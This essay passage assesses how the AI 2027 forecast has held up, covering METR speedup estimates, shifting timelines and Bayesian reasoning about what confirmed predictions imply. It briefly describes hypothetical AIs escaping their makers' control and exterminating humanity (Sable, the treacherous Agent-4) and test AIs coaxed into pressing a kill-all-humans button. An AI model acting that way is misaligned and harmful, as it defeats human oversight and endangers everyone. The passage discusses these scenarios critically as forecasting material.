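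The scenario's December 2027 comes 32 months after publication. At 65 percent of the scenario's pace, the events up to that date would take 32/0.65, or about 49 months, and finish around the middle of 2029. The percentage depends on how the predictions are averaged. Seven of the 15 numerical predictions concerned computing power, so the authors averaged within categories first to get 65 percent. Counting each prediction equally gives 75 percent, even with the February data, and would put the finish in late 2028.

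In its review, AI Futures Project judged most of the predictions without numbers to be on pace, but some of these were easy. The group admits that the account of how companies train a model to follow written principles was already true on publication day. The scenario clearly overstated the leading company's advantage over its American rivals. It put them three to nine months behind OpenBrain, while the team now estimates the real gap at two months or less. That error matters to the plot because a single company with a comfortable lead is much easier for one committee to control.

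Kokotajlo's forecasts of when powerful AI would arrive changed a good deal over the years. The table shows the year by which he gave it an even chance of arriving, except in the last row, which shows the year in which he thought it likely to arrive.

| Date of estimate | Kokotajlo's date | What it refers to |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | about 2070 | AI roughly equal to humans |
| Early 2020 | about 2050 | AI roughly equal to humans |
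| November 2020 | 2030 | A point of no return |
| August 2021 | 2029 | Advanced AI |
| December 2022 | 2027 | Advanced AI |
| April 2025 | 2028 | Advanced AI |
| January 2026 | Late 2029 | Automated Coder |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Automated Coder |
| November 2026 | 2027 | Superhuman AI Researcher |

AI Futures Project reconstructed the earliest entries from old remarks, so they are approximate. The rows are also hard to compare exactly because the definitions change. The fastest change, from 2050 to 2030, happened during 2020, before he had written either scenario. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported the move to mid-2028, and Lifland's date moved by a similar amount. The August update, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, moved the dates only slightly earlier.

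METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times would not have surprised METR, and that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. From this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was multiplying the pace of progress by about 1.7, which put reality five months ahead of the scenario in *AI 2027*. In November they all expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed down. They defined this as an AI that a company would prefer on its own to a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. They gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually everything before 2028.

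The team had graded the scenario as too fast, but nine months later it looked slightly slow. This counts in favor of the scenario and against the team's newer model. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of that model had put the probability of so large a speed-up by November at under 4 percent. The team openly acknowledged the error but could not yet explain it with confidence.

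The new dates also share much of their evidence. Lifland and colleagues extended several trends, which put the Superhuman AI Researcher between mid-2027 and mid-2028. A version of their model adjusted to fit METR's estimate gave February 2027. METR's estimate concerned one company, and some of the other trends came from what that company reported about its own staff and tasks. If those reports are too optimistic, several of the dates will be too early for the same reason.

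### The critics' record

The critics of 2025 also made predictions, though fewer of them gave numbers. SE Gyges treated it as an open question whether coding assistants greatly speed up research. There was good evidence for doubt at the time, because METR's randomized trial of early 2025 tools found that experienced open-source programmers took longer when they could use AI. By November 2026, METR's estimate for Anthropic strongly indicated a speedup. Gyges was right about early 2025, but anyone who extended that doubt to late 2026 was wrong.

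Gyges also objected that OpenBrain had no serious American competitors. This criticism has held up better, since the real companies turned out to be much closer together than the scenario had them. The prediction in the critique's title, *AGI probably not 2027*, remains open, as do Lunt's predictions for that year.

titotal declined to offer an alternative model, but did enter the team's contest with *Slopworld*, a scenario that titotal says is not a forecast. Among the few things the critique does state with confidence is that a "software-only singularity" won't work, meaning that AI can't improve itself explosively without a matching growth in hardware. A company that has doubled its speed hasn't had an explosion, so this claim could still be right. It is harder to be confident of it than it was in June 2025.

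Gary Marcus's point that the scenario's ending requires much more than coding still holds, because we can't infer from faster research how officials would vote on a suspicious AI.

### Working out what an event confirms

When part of a scenario comes true, readers may be tempted to believe the rest. Bayes' rule shows how far they should go. It multiplies the odds someone gave a hypothesis before an event by a ratio:

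new odds = old odds × (chance of the event if the hypothesis is true / chance of the event if it is false).

Suppose a reader of *AI 2027* in April 2025 thought that useful coding agents had an 80 percent chance of arriving by early 2026 if AI progress was fast, and a 40 percent chance if it was slow. The agents did arrive by then, and she had thought this twice as likely if progress was fast, so her odds of fast progress should double. If she had put fast progress at 25 percent, or odds of 1 to 3, she should now put it at 40 percent, or odds of 2 to 3. That is a substantial change, but she should still think slow progress is more likely.

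The same reader may also wonder whether AI will develop hostile goals. If people who expect hostile goals and people who expect friendly ones gave the agents the same chance of arriving, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the agents' arrival doesn't change her odds. *AI 2027* predicted both the agents and a treacherous Agent-4, but being right about the agents doesn't make the treachery more likely. Fast progress could still make hostile goals more dangerous by leaving less time to find and fix them, but that is a separate argument that needs evidence about how long fixing them takes.

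Frightening behaviour can be weak evidence about an AI's goals. In *What 2026 Looks Like*, researchers find that some AIs will press a button that kills all humans, while in other contrived situations AIs refuse, or explain that Islam is true. Kokotajlo told Asterisk that he included the Islam example as a kind of control group. He later tried the religious question on ChatGPT and mostly succeeded, after a lot of coaxing. If researchers can coax an AI into saying almost anything, an alarming answer is nearly as likely from a harmless model as from a hostile one. Unprompted behaviour would distinguish the two much better.

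### Two other ways to mark the line

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* separates story from argument more sharply than *AI 2027* does. Yudkowsky and Soares present the story of Sable, an AI that escapes its makers' control and eventually wipes out humanity, as only one way events could go. In the other parts of the book, they make the case for expecting extinction.

Yudkowsky and Soares also distinguish easy predictions from hard ones. Anyone can predict that an ice cube will melt in a glass of hot water, even though nobody can predict where each molecule will go. Similarly, they think it is easy to predict that a superintelligence would win but hard to predict how. If they are right, a flaw in Sable's plan does little to weaken their conclusion.

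The distinction is sound, but it can't show which kind of prediction extinction is. The ice cube's melting is easy to predict because people have watched a lot of ice melt and understand why it does. Nobody has watched a superintelligence do anything, so confidence about extinction has to come from the book's arguments about training and goals. Critics can check a scenario's predictions for 2025 and 2026 as those years pass, but if it predicts only the end point, they may have nothing to check until it is too late. And if labels work as poorly as the experiments suggest, some readers will remember Sable better than the arguments.

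The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) published five scenarios side by side. According to CFG, the team worked from August 2024 to April 2025 and began with 25 factors that could shape the course of AI. CFG compares this starting point to the methods of Shell and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Listing the factors before writing any plot makes the team less likely to judge their importance by how well they fit one gripping story. With five scenarios, readers can also see that a different assumption, such as AI running into technical limits, leads to a different world.

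Readers of five parallel stories may give each about a 20 percent chance simply because there are five, even though the five may not be equally likely and may not cover every likely future. Without probabilities, it is also unclear what would count as a failure, since at least one scenario will usually look roughly right. Readers can still use evidence to shift weight between the scenarios. For example, METR's estimate of late 2026 fits badly with the scenario in which AI stalls and stays narrow, so that scenario should now get less weight than it did in April 2025.

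### Questions to put to a scenario

- Which of its claims has somebody measured, and which did the author make up?
- Who chose the settings of any model behind its dates, and how far do the dates move under other reasonable choices?
- Which events does the ending depend on, and which could the author replace without changing it?
- Did the author know the ending before writing the steps that lead to it?
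- What would have to happen, and by when, for the author to admit being wrong?
- Who graded the author's earlier predictions, and how did other people's predictions from the same time turn out?
- If one of its events has come true, how likely was that event according to people who reject the scenario?
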